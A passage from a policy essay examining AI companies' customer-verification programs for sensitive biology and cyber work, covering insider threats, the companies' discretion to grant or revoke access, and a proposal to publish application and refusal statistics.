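Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute the conclusion. If the conclusion is correct, the culprit had the employer and expertise that a verification program checks for.

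OpenAI's biology terms address this with channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These measures might expose a scientist acting alone if colleagues notice something suspicious. They offer little protection when the institution itself directs the work, and even after investigating, Anthropic could not determine the purpose of some of the research described in its threat report. Continued monitoring is the main safeguard left, so exempting verified customers from data retention is questionable.

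### Who decides

Verification gives AI companies power over who can do certain kinds of research. Forrester complained that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards "without any real public governance structure". Anthropic can narrow or withdraw verified access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can suspend access under its biology terms whenever it considers this necessary for the safety of its services or business.

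Early access also tends to go to large firms. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies that had signed up to support its program. Eight are banks or other financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. The choice is defensible because these companies protect systems that millions of people use, but smaller defenders face many of the same attackers with less help.

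Someone has to make these decisions, and the companies know their models best. Anthropic already shares a little of this power by accepting evidence from outside bodies such as CREST, which accredits penetration testers. Government involvement adds another check, but mainly by one government, which may not reassure foreign applicants. Publishing the number of applications and refusals by country and type of applicant would take the companies little effort and let outsiders see whether independent researchers are getting access, without telling impostors how to pass.
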